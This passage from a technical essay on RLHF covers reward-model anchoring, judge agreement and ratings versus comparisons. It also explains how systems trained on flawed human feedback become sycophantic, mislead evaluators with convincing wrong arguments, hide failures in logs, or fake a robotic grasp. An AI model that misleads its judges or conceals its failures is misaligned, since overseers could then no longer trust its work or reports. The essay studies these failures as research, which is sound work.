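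Groups without names had the same problem. Comparisons give only relative answers, so in both cases some absolute information has to be added. Supplying it can take more work for preferences, because one labelled photograph per group was enough for a whole collection, while preferences leave an unknown constant for every prompt. A neural network treats similar prompts alike, so the constants won't be arbitrary in practice, but the comparisons don't ensure that they are correct.

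The constant does no harm when a system only chooses between answers to one prompt, because it cancels out. It matters when someone uses the score to decide whether to show an answer at all, which examples to keep for training, or whether a system is good enough to release. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that its best reward model's scores on a standard test ran from −33.5 to about 2.7, and that an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

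Developers often choose the zero point of the scores for convenience. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores add up to zero, and Christiano and colleagues shifted theirs to average zero. Both methods would put zero in the middle even if every item were terrible. Stiennon and colleagues instead shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' answers. Zero then means roughly "as good as a typical human answer". But the shift is the same for every prompt, so it can't correct one prompt whose scores are all too high.

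### What can supply an anchor

Ratings are the most direct way to give a reward model's scores a fixed meaning. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, people rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). A model trained to predict these ratings produces scores on the same scale, although strict and lenient raters may still rate the same answer differently.

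The same annotators could also choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. In one example, the question was what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers were 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day. Wang and colleagues left these verdicts out of the reward model's training data.

We could use "neither" judgments by imagining a barely acceptable answer to every prompt, fixing its score at zero, and treating "neither" as a win for the imagined answer over both real ones. If the two Singapore answers scored 7 and 6, the combined loss would be about 13. If they scored −6 and −7, it would be about 0.003, so the two reward models in the earlier example would no longer fit equally well.

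People may be able to answer this kind of question consistently. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of annotators judged 119 examples and agreed 84% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, but 72% of the time about which of two answers was better. The rate of agreement expected by chance differs between the two questions, because people will often agree that an answer is acceptable if most answers are, and because the second question allowed ties. The figures give no reason to avoid asking people whether an answer is acceptable, though they don't show that this is easier than comparing two answers.

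Sun and colleagues propose comparing answers to different prompts. If a judge prefers an answer about chocolate to one about tax, the constants for the two prompts no longer cancel. Enough such comparisons would leave one unknown constant for the whole dataset, which a few answers of known quality could determine.

They proposed comparing answers across prompts for a different reason. Two answers to the same prompt are often so similar that annotators make many mistakes. In their model, an annotator who orders 67% of pairs correctly would get 78% right if the answers varied twice as much in quality. Their experiments support this reasoning, since comparing across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were alike.

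But existing reward models, not people, made these comparisons. If developers had trained those models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, the models' scores for different prompts may not have been comparable. A person would also find such comparisons difficult, because it is unclear what would make advice about chocolate better than advice about tax.

Written criteria, or *rubrics*, can also supply an anchor. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a checklist for each question, based on a reference answer. Some items are "essential", and an answer that omits one is invalid. For the chocolate question, an essential item might be advice to contact a vet. Two answers without it would both fail, even if one were better written. The anchor is only as good as the reference answer, so someone still has to know what a good answer contains.

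### Why the first researchers asked for comparisons

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with a very inhuman body. It also had to work with non-experts and take little of their time. Comparing two clips took a contractor three to five seconds, and the tasks with human feedback took 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

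Their main reason for using comparisons, though, was that people made them consistently. They also used simulated feedback to test whether the algorithm learned more easily from comparisons than from the exact reward of each clip. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. They think this is because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict.

In the Atari games, the rewards had already been reduced to little more than plus or minus, which removes that problem. The two methods gave different results there, but neither was consistently better. As with the network that estimated ages, the gain in the robot tasks came from how the network learned, and rescaling the rewards might have achieved some of it.

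The reward model learned much more from each comparison of clips than from each comparison of single frames, because people needed some time to understand a situation however short the clip was. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they showed more context.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their small model's summaries to the ones the posters wrote 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the rate was 43%. Part of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. For their largest model, adjusting for length lowered the rate by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%.

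### How often judges agreed

With two options, judges who click at random agree half the time. The early studies of RLHF for language models report these rates:

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | labellers and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | labellers with each other | 72% |
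| Ouyang and colleagues | labellers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | labellers who did not | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | crowd workers and researchers | about 63% |

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports the lowest figure. Crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose one to continue with. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and dismissed the weakest. The two groups also judged different material, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the labellers' training.

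Agreement also depends on how close the answers are. In the summary study, it ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. When researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, so many of the disagreements were evidently not fixed differences in taste.

If each comparison has a right answer and judges err independently, 72% agreement means that each judge is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three such judges should then agree with a fourth 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, very close to this prediction. Much of the noise therefore seems to have been the kind that averages out. But this calculation wouldn't reveal systematic errors that labellers and researchers share. Bai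 and colleagues mention that their workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

Researchers disagree about whether removing noisy comparisons improves a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found no improvement when they removed low-confidence labels, or labellers who often disagreed with others. But Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of pairs on which annotators differed most, and found that their reward model's accuracy was one percentage point lower without this step.

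They also report that weighted kappa, the measure of agreement used for the eye doctors, rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after they discarded outlying answers and pairs without a clear winner. Removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so 0.49 is a better guide than 0.88 to how reliable the annotators were.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Wang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, compared ratings and preferences as training data for reward models. Three to five annotators rated both answers in each pair, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call the answers equal, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. After filtering, 7,118 preferences remained.

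The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Preferences and ratings matched much more closely here than in the data of Bansal and colleagues, where they often disagreed, but these annotators had just rated both answers when they compared them. The comparisons still added information, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

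The researchers then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

| Training data and loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then preferences with strength | 93.7% |
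| Preferences with strength first, then ratings | 92.2% |

The ordinary loss for training on preferences treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. When the loss was multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, reward models trained on preferences scored almost as well as those trained on ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information the annotators gave. The models trained on ratings did well even though RewardBench tests only comparisons, which if anything favours models trained on preferences.

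Differences of about a point are small, and the researchers selected the version of each model that did best on RewardBench itself, which makes the ranking less certain. A second test showed a clearer advantage for real preferences. The researchers trained a chatbot directly on pairs, without a reward model, and had a version of GPT-4 compare its answers with those of another chatbot. Its win rate was 38.1% before this training. Training on the annotators' preferences raised it to 40.4%, while training instead on preferences worked out from the ratings lowered it to 32.6%.

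The best reward model was first trained on ratings, which have a fixed zero, but its final scores did not keep that zero. They ran from −33.5 to 2.7 after the model was trained on preferences and a final step exaggerated the changes from that training. A developer who wants both accuracy and a meaningful zero would have to use ratings throughout training or check the final scores against ratings.

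*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, accurate scores limit the error in predicted preferences. For example, if each score is within 0.2 of the truth, the difference between two scores is within 0.4 of the true difference, and the predicted probability is off by at most 0.1. The reverse doesn't hold, because predicted preferences can be perfect even when every score is wrong by the same amount.

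### Whether the loss needs pairs

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry loss, because choosing the best of several answers requires only ranking them correctly, not estimating the probability that a judge prefers one to another. They split every pair, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier on the single answers. The classifier learns which kinds of answer tend to win, and its output serves as the reward.

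They tested this in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, using each reward model to choose the best of 500 answers. The classifiers usually did better than the Bradley-Terry models and lost less accuracy when more labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. If the agreement rates above reflect independent errors, more than 10% of human labels are wrong, which would favour the classifiers.

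But reward models again took the place of human annotators, and the random errors added to their answers may not resemble human errors. The reward models that Sun and colleagues trained were small networks or decision trees that used fixed text features, whereas developers usually retrain a whole language model.

Getting the order of the scores right is not always enough. Suppose a system can either give an answer that always scores 5 or take a gamble that scores 9 or 0 with equal probability. The safe answer has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If we square all the scores, their order stays the same, but the gamble now averages 40.5 and the safe answer 25. A system trained to maximise its average reward would switch to the gamble, so the distances between scores matter for that kind of training.

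The classifier's scores still have no zero point separating good answers from bad ones. Every pair contributes one winner and one loser, so the answers to any prompt win half their comparisons on average, even if all of them are harmful. Sun and colleagues change how the algorithm uses people's choices, but people still make those choices by comparing answers.

### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

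Comparisons are still used, though people now supply only part of the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pairwise comparisons as common because they are simple and fit naturally with models of choice. Both reasons could hold even if people were no more accurate when they compare.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a stage of RLHF whose reward model learned from two sets of human preferences and artificially generated safety data. The reward model is *generative*, meaning that it reads two answers and writes out a judgement instead of producing only a number. Training rewarded it for predicting both the preference and a helpfulness score for each answer, so it learned from both relative and absolute judgements.

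According to the report on the model, generative reward models handle new material better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a system to exploit. In 2024, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to compare two answers in words scored 90% or less on RewardBench, below every model in the table above.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same preference data. For each prompt, the system produces several answers, and a model trained on human judgements compares every possible pair. These comparisons then train the system. Eight answers would need 28 comparisons, far too many for people to make during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their preference data, so we can't infer from NVIDIA's practice how much the strongest closed models depend on human comparisons.

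For mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, which gives a reward with a clear zero point and requires no comparison. Rubrics extend this approach to questions that a program can't check. *RLBFF* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, training reward models to answer yes or no and calculating the reward from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Comparisons are still needed alongside rubrics, because someone has to find out which criteria matter. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers while the system is training and turns the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to eight percentage points over rubrics people had written in advance.

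*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested how well rubrics predict which long research reports people prefer. General rubrics written by people did little better than chance. Rubrics written for each question by a model trained on human preferences were right about 65% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the human preferences, though adding rewards for the rubrics' format and apparent quality helped slightly.

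## What goes wrong when the judge knows less than the system

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps when they can tell which answer is better and only sometimes make mistakes. But if the judges don't know what chocolate does to a dog, a long, confident answer will mislead many of them in the same direction, and adding more such judges doesn't help.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

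Suppose a judge's impression s of an answer depends on the answer's true quality q, its persuasiveness p and the judge's own strictness h:

s = q + wp − h.

The weight w describes how strongly persuasive writing sways the judge. For a judge who could check every claim, it would be zero. When the judge compares answers A and B, the same strictness applies to both and drops out:

judged gap = (q_A − q_B) + w(p_A − p_B).

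This is why the eye doctors could disagree about the diagnosis and still largely agree about which eye was worse. But persuasiveness is a property of each answer, so comparing two answers cancels its effect on the judge only if they are equally persuasive.

Suppose A is now the reassuring answer about chocolate and B is the advice to ring a vet. A is worse by 0.5 but more persuasive by 1, and w is 0.8. The judged gap is then −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, and A wins 57% of the votes by the Bradley-Terry formula. If the judges were vets and w were 0.2, the judged gap would be −0.3 and A would win 43%.

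More votes make the wrong result more likely. A single vote favors the worse answer 57% of the time, a majority of 101 votes favors it about 93% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does. The error can't be detected from the votes, because they would look the same if A were better by 0.3 and no more persuasive than B. This is another failure of identifiability, and it is harder to fix than the missing names or the missing zero. A few class labels are enough to name the groups, but fixing this error requires someone who knows about dogs and chocolate, or a way to find out.

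Asking the judge to score each answer doesn't solve the problem either. Subtracting one score from the other gives the same judged gap as comparing the answers directly, unless the change in format alters how much persuasiveness affects the judge.

### What training does with a one-sided error

A reward model that fits these votes gives each answer a score of q + 0.8p, plus a constant. The system is then trained to raise that score, and persuasiveness may be easier to improve than quality. Suppose the same amount of training could raise quality by 1 or persuasiveness by 2. The gain in quality would add 1 to the score, while the gain in persuasiveness would add 1.6. If the system can't produce the right answer, persuasiveness may be the only thing it can improve.

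All of this can happen without any intention to deceive. A program that picks the highest-scoring of ten answers will pick the most persuasive one if all ten are equally good. If quality and persuasiveness vary equally and independently, the chosen answer is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.96 in persuasiveness. A flawed reward can therefore still improve answers. It does the most harm when the answers differ little in quality, or when the more persuasive ones tend to be worse.

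In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a bad trait more common. They study an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards. The trait becomes more common if answers that have it get a larger multiplier on average than answers that don't.

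Suppose 30% of a system's answers agree with a user's mistaken belief, and these score 0.3 higher than answers that correct it. After training, the share that agrees is

0.3e^(0.3β) / (0.3e^(0.3β) + 0.7).

This is 37% when β is 1, 66% when it is 5, and 90% when it is 10. A reward difference of 0.3 corresponds to winning only 57% of votes, but strong training can make the system produce the favored kind of response nearly every time.

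The example gives all agreeing answers the same reward. When rewards vary, corrections can have the higher average reward and still become less common under strong training, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest. If a system almost never agrees with the mistake before training, there is little agreement to amplify. When only 0.1% of its original answers agree, the strongest training in the example raises that to about 2%. Shapira and colleagues found reward gaps in favour of agreement on a substantial share of prompts, and these gaps changed the systems' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

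Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer RLHF, warned in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that systems trained on what people can measure may get better at the measure without getting better at what people want.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training and real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

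The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with Python experience for the programming task. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program. They could consult the passage and run their own tests on the programs. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

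The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The other was trained on people's judgements of single answers to reading questions. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The rule matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another.

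| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, single judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF made people approve more answers in all three cases, but barely made the answers more correct. Evaluators of the model trained on single judgements were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two options.

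Approval of wrong answers on the reading task rose by about 24 percentage points with both comparisons and single judgements as feedback, so neither format prevented the problem. The two formats can't be compared fairly here, because the comparisons covered many kinds of chatbot questions, while the single judgements were about this task and had no time limit. The evaluators always judged one output at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better by comparing two.

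The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. In one case, the trained model's faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

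Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the correct answers. These models became more accurate, and people approved their wrong answers much less often than after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the main cause was the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators didn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators lacked time more than expertise. A judge who also lacks expertise may be even easier to mislead.

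### Agreeing with the user

The most appealing answer can also depend on the judge. An owner who already believes that chocolate is harmless may like an answer that agrees. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with someone when the facts or the situation call for a correction.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much human comparisons favor answers that agree with the user. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed what the user had said. On test examples, the model's labels for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched people's labels about 92% of the time.

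| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers of Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The more agreeable answer often deserved to win because the user was right, and the preference for agreement was clear when the user made a valid factual claim.

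The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, people on Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The crowd workers also favored the more agreeable answer, by 3.4 points, while people in Community Alignment favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. People evidently don't always reward flattery, and how researchers recruit and instruct them may affect how much they do.

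A small preference can still matter. Winning 59% of the time corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36 under the Bradley-Terry formula, slightly more than the 0.3 that strong training amplified in the example above. The 59% includes cases where agreement was right, and the preference would do no harm if the reward model could tell those cases from the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on data full of valid claims may instead learn to reward agreement in general.

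Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human comparisons. When the researchers put a description of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. In another experiment, they trained a small model with an automated judge. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when the instructions de-emphasised them.

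### Judges who see only part of the work

A judge may know the subject well and still not see what the system did. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. People comparing the clips could recognise a good grasp, but the clips didn't show whether the hand was actually holding anything.

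The same thing can happen with text. Suppose two systems install software, and each succeeds 70% of the time. The judge sees only a log of messages from each. One system reports every failure in its log, while the other's log always looks clean. The logs look equally good in the 70% of cases where the first system succeeds, and the judge prefers the clean log in the other 30%. If ties count as half a win for each, the system that hides its failures wins 65% of comparisons, although it succeeds no more often. It would still win 65% if it succeeded only 40% of the time, because its log would look the same.

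*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the judge sees only part of what a system does, RLHF can produce systems that make their work look better than it is, or that spend effort on impressing the judge at the expense of the work. Both can happen even if the judge reasons sensibly about what is visible.

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how much model judges benefit from more information about what they are judging. They collected 6,858 pairs of websites and small applications written by AI systems. For each pair, a person had tried both versions and chosen one. Gemini 3 Flash predicted this choice 65.6% of the time from the code alone and 67.6% with a screenshot. When it also received a record of another AI system clicking and typing in each application, its accuracy rose to 69.1%. A second model judge, GPT 5.6 Luna,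 showed no clear benefit.

The researchers found a larger effect when they used such judgements for training. A system trained with a reward model that was given only code wrote longer code, and had more applications fail to build, than one whose reward model was given only the recorded interactions.

However, the people whose choices served as the standard also knew only part of how the applications behaved. They spent one to ten minutes with the two applications, so a fault that appears after an hour of use, or only when someone attacks the site, would rarely have affected their vote. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would miss the same faults.

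### Strong models trained on weak preferences

Researchers can't easily study how people would supervise systems far more capable than themselves, but they can have a weak model supervise a strong one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments of this kind at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. The researchers trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model on those labels. They hoped that the strong model already understood the task well enough to follow the intention behind the labels instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

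They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

The strong ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model when trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 70% accuracy has recovered half of the gap between a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors.

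Some of this loss was avoidable. When the researchers first trained the student on the text of the answers, without any preferences, it recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total to between 30% and 40%. But the researchers found that moment by checking against the correct labels, which a real supervisor of a stronger system wouldn't have.

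In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used models with one or two billion parameters to supervise models with eight billion on six public preference datasets. On new pairs from the same dataset, students trained in the simplest way came within about one percentage point of the ceiling on average. This looks better than the earlier results, but the supervisors were often close to the ceiling already, which makes the recovered share very unstable. For one pair of models, it ranged from −89% to 173% across three datasets about helpfulness.

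The students did worse on preferences from other datasets, falling 6.4 points short of the ceiling on average. Only about 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels. The rest remained when the strong model learned from the original labels, so a reward model can generalize poorly to new data even without weak supervision. Le and colleagues' method, which keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before training, nearly eliminated the part due to weak labels but left most of the shortfall.

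These experiments can't show what happens when the original labels are wrong, because those labels define the ceiling. If most annotators preferred the reassuring answer about chocolate, the ceiling model would learn to prefer it too, and a student that did the same would count as a complete success. Burns and colleagues also point out that future systems may imitate human mistakes more readily than the students in these experiments imitated the mistakes of small models, since future systems will have learned from a great deal of human writing.

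### Whether comparing makes the problem worse

So far, the weight on persuasiveness has been the same whether the judge compares or scores. But comparing could increase that weight, because seeing two answers side by side may draw the judge's attention to an obvious difference in style and away from a less obvious one in substance.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models as judges. It used ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and *adversarial* pairs, in which one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instructions. The figures show how often each model agreed with people about which answer was better.

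| Model judge | Adversarial, scoring | Adversarial, comparing | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing did worse than scoring on every adversarial test and better on every ordinary one. Its advantage on ordinary pairs is partly due to the researchers' use of whole-number scores there, which often tie. On the adversarial pairs they used weighted scores, which rarely tie, and the disadvantage of comparing shrank from 16 percentage points for the weakest model to 2 for the strongest.

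In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, the judge model had correctly described the flaw in an answer but still preferred it. Having the model analyse each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, about the same as its accuracy with scoring. But on ordinary pairs, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that four model judges had already compared and scored. They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when comparing, but only about 9% of the time when scoring.

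These figures measure how often a verdict changed, not how often it was right, and any rewording might tip a close comparison. A judge who gives nearly every answer the same score will also rarely change a verdict. When answers followed all their formatting instructions equally well, so that a tie was correct, the models gave tied scores 85% to 93% of the time but called comparisons a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. Ties don't explain the whole difference, because scoring also remained accurate when an assertive answer broke one or two instructions, while comparing became much less accurate.

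In the earlier model, comparing removes the judge's strictness but may raise w. Suppose w is 0.4 when judges score the two chocolate answers and 0.8 when they compare them. The judged gap is then −0.1 with scores, slightly favouring the vet, and +0.3 with comparisons. Cities, circles and piano notes involved little persuasion, which may be one reason people compared them so well. We don't know whether comparing makes people more susceptible to style, as it does with some language models.

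### Close calls and long tasks

As systems improve, more comparisons become close. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many judgements it takes to show that people prefer one system to another across many prompts. Let δ be the winner's margin over 50%, so that a system preferred 55% of the time has a margin of 0.05. For a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisive judgements needed is about

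n = (1.96 + 1.28)²/(4δ²) = 2.63/δ².

A margin of 0.10 requires about 260 judgements, a margin of 0.05 about 1,050, and a margin of 0.02 about 6,600. Even on Chatbot Arena, 17.6% of the pairs of systems with at least 200 judgements had a margin of 0.10 or less. On a similar site for comparing programs, 41% did. These numbers leave out ties, so a study with many ties needs more judgements in total.

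Detecting a small difference between two systems therefore often takes hundreds or thousands of judgements. A reward model can pool evidence from many prompts, so it doesn't need that many votes on each pair of answers. But one vote on a pair of nearly equal answers may mean very little. *The Coin Flip Judge?* showed this for model judges, whose verdicts were unstable.

A one-sided error also does the most damage when the two systems are close in quality. If one system's answers are better by 0.2, it should win 55% of comparisons. But if the other system's answers are more persuasive by 0.5, and w is 0.8, the judged gap becomes 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and the better system wins only 45%. After a thousand judgements, we could be highly confident that people prefer the worse system.

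Comparing also takes more work than scoring when tasks are long, because the judge has to inspect two programs instead of one. To compare two applications, Chi and colleagues' model judges needed a record of 30 actions for each, and they judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

If a reviewer has a fixed amount of time, comparing two outputs leaves less time for each. Suppose a reviewer who spends ten minutes on one program has a 63% chance of finding a particular fault, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same until it is found. With five minutes for each of two programs, the chance of finding a given fault falls to 39%. Comparing can make up for some of this if the programs are nearly identical, because the reviewer can focus on where they differ. This doesn't help when two systems solve a long task in different ways.

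Chi and colleagues also had model judges check one application at a time against specific requirements, such as whether a game character can stand on a platform. The judges were 77.0% accurate when they worked from the code and 81.6% accurate when they could use recorded interactions. With this method, judges don't have to inspect a second application, but someone has to know which requirements to check.

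### Whether judging stays easier than producing

One reply is that a judge doesn't need to know as much as the system, because recognising a good result is easier than producing one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues assumed this when they proposed using reward models to supervise more capable systems.

The reply works well for tasks whose results are easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. A computer can check a formal proof that no person would have found. People who couldn't program a simulated robot to do a backflip could see whether it had done one. In these cases a more capable system is no harder to judge, and the judge often doesn't need a second answer for comparison.

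Wen and colleagues' reading task, by contrast, had only two possible answers. Leike and colleagues had excluded such tasks from their assumption unless the system also explained its answer. Every answer in the reading task did come with an argument, but RLHF made the arguments for wrong answers more convincing. An explanation helps only if the judge can check it more easily than the answer itself.

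Programming lies in between. One failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass a few tests and still have faults. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were reasonably good at finding faults in the original model's programs, but much worse after training had favoured programs that pass simple tests. So how easy a program is to judge also depends on what the system has learned about the judge's methods.

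In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested weaker model judges on answers from stronger models. One judge could solve only 12.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles by itself, while the model it judged could solve 62.5%. A second model that criticised the answers helped this judge to reject wrong ones. It often pointed to something specific that the judge could check without being able to solve the task, such as an example that contradicted the proposed rule for a puzzle, or an input on which a program failed.

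Critics reduced judges' approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models. For the other two, the critic mistook wrong answers for right ones about as often as the judge did, and the judge checked less once it could summarise the critic's opinion.

Medical advice, long research reports and plans whose effects take years to appear offer fewer such checks. Two answers about a dog that ate chocolate can both be clear, consistent and detailed, and reading them more closely won't show which is safe to follow. The judge has to know how much chocolate is dangerous for a dog of that weight, or look it up in a reliable source.

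## Methods that help weaker judges

There are two ways to help a judge who doesn't know how much chocolate is dangerous for a dog. Researchers can change the question to one the judge knows enough to answer, or they can give the judge more information, such as a second model's criticism of the answer being judged.

### Ruling out an answer

In machine learning, a *complementary label* marks a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's problem isn't the heart without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such labels in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* to measure how often an AI system is right on questions that no single specialist can answer.

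One method uses multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer belongs to that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option. The specialist judges a single option without comparing it with the others.

Now take the questions that received a "no", and let q be the share on which the system avoided the ruled-out option. This share is higher than the system's accuracy A, because a system can avoid one wrong option by choosing another. A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, each equally likely to be the one ruled out, so it avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

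q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. A system that guessed at random would avoid it 75% of the time, and the formula then gives the correct accuracy of 25%.

The formula multiplies q by K − 1, so it also multiplies any chance error in q. Matching the precision of ordinary labels, which give the right answer, takes

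1 + (K − 2)/A

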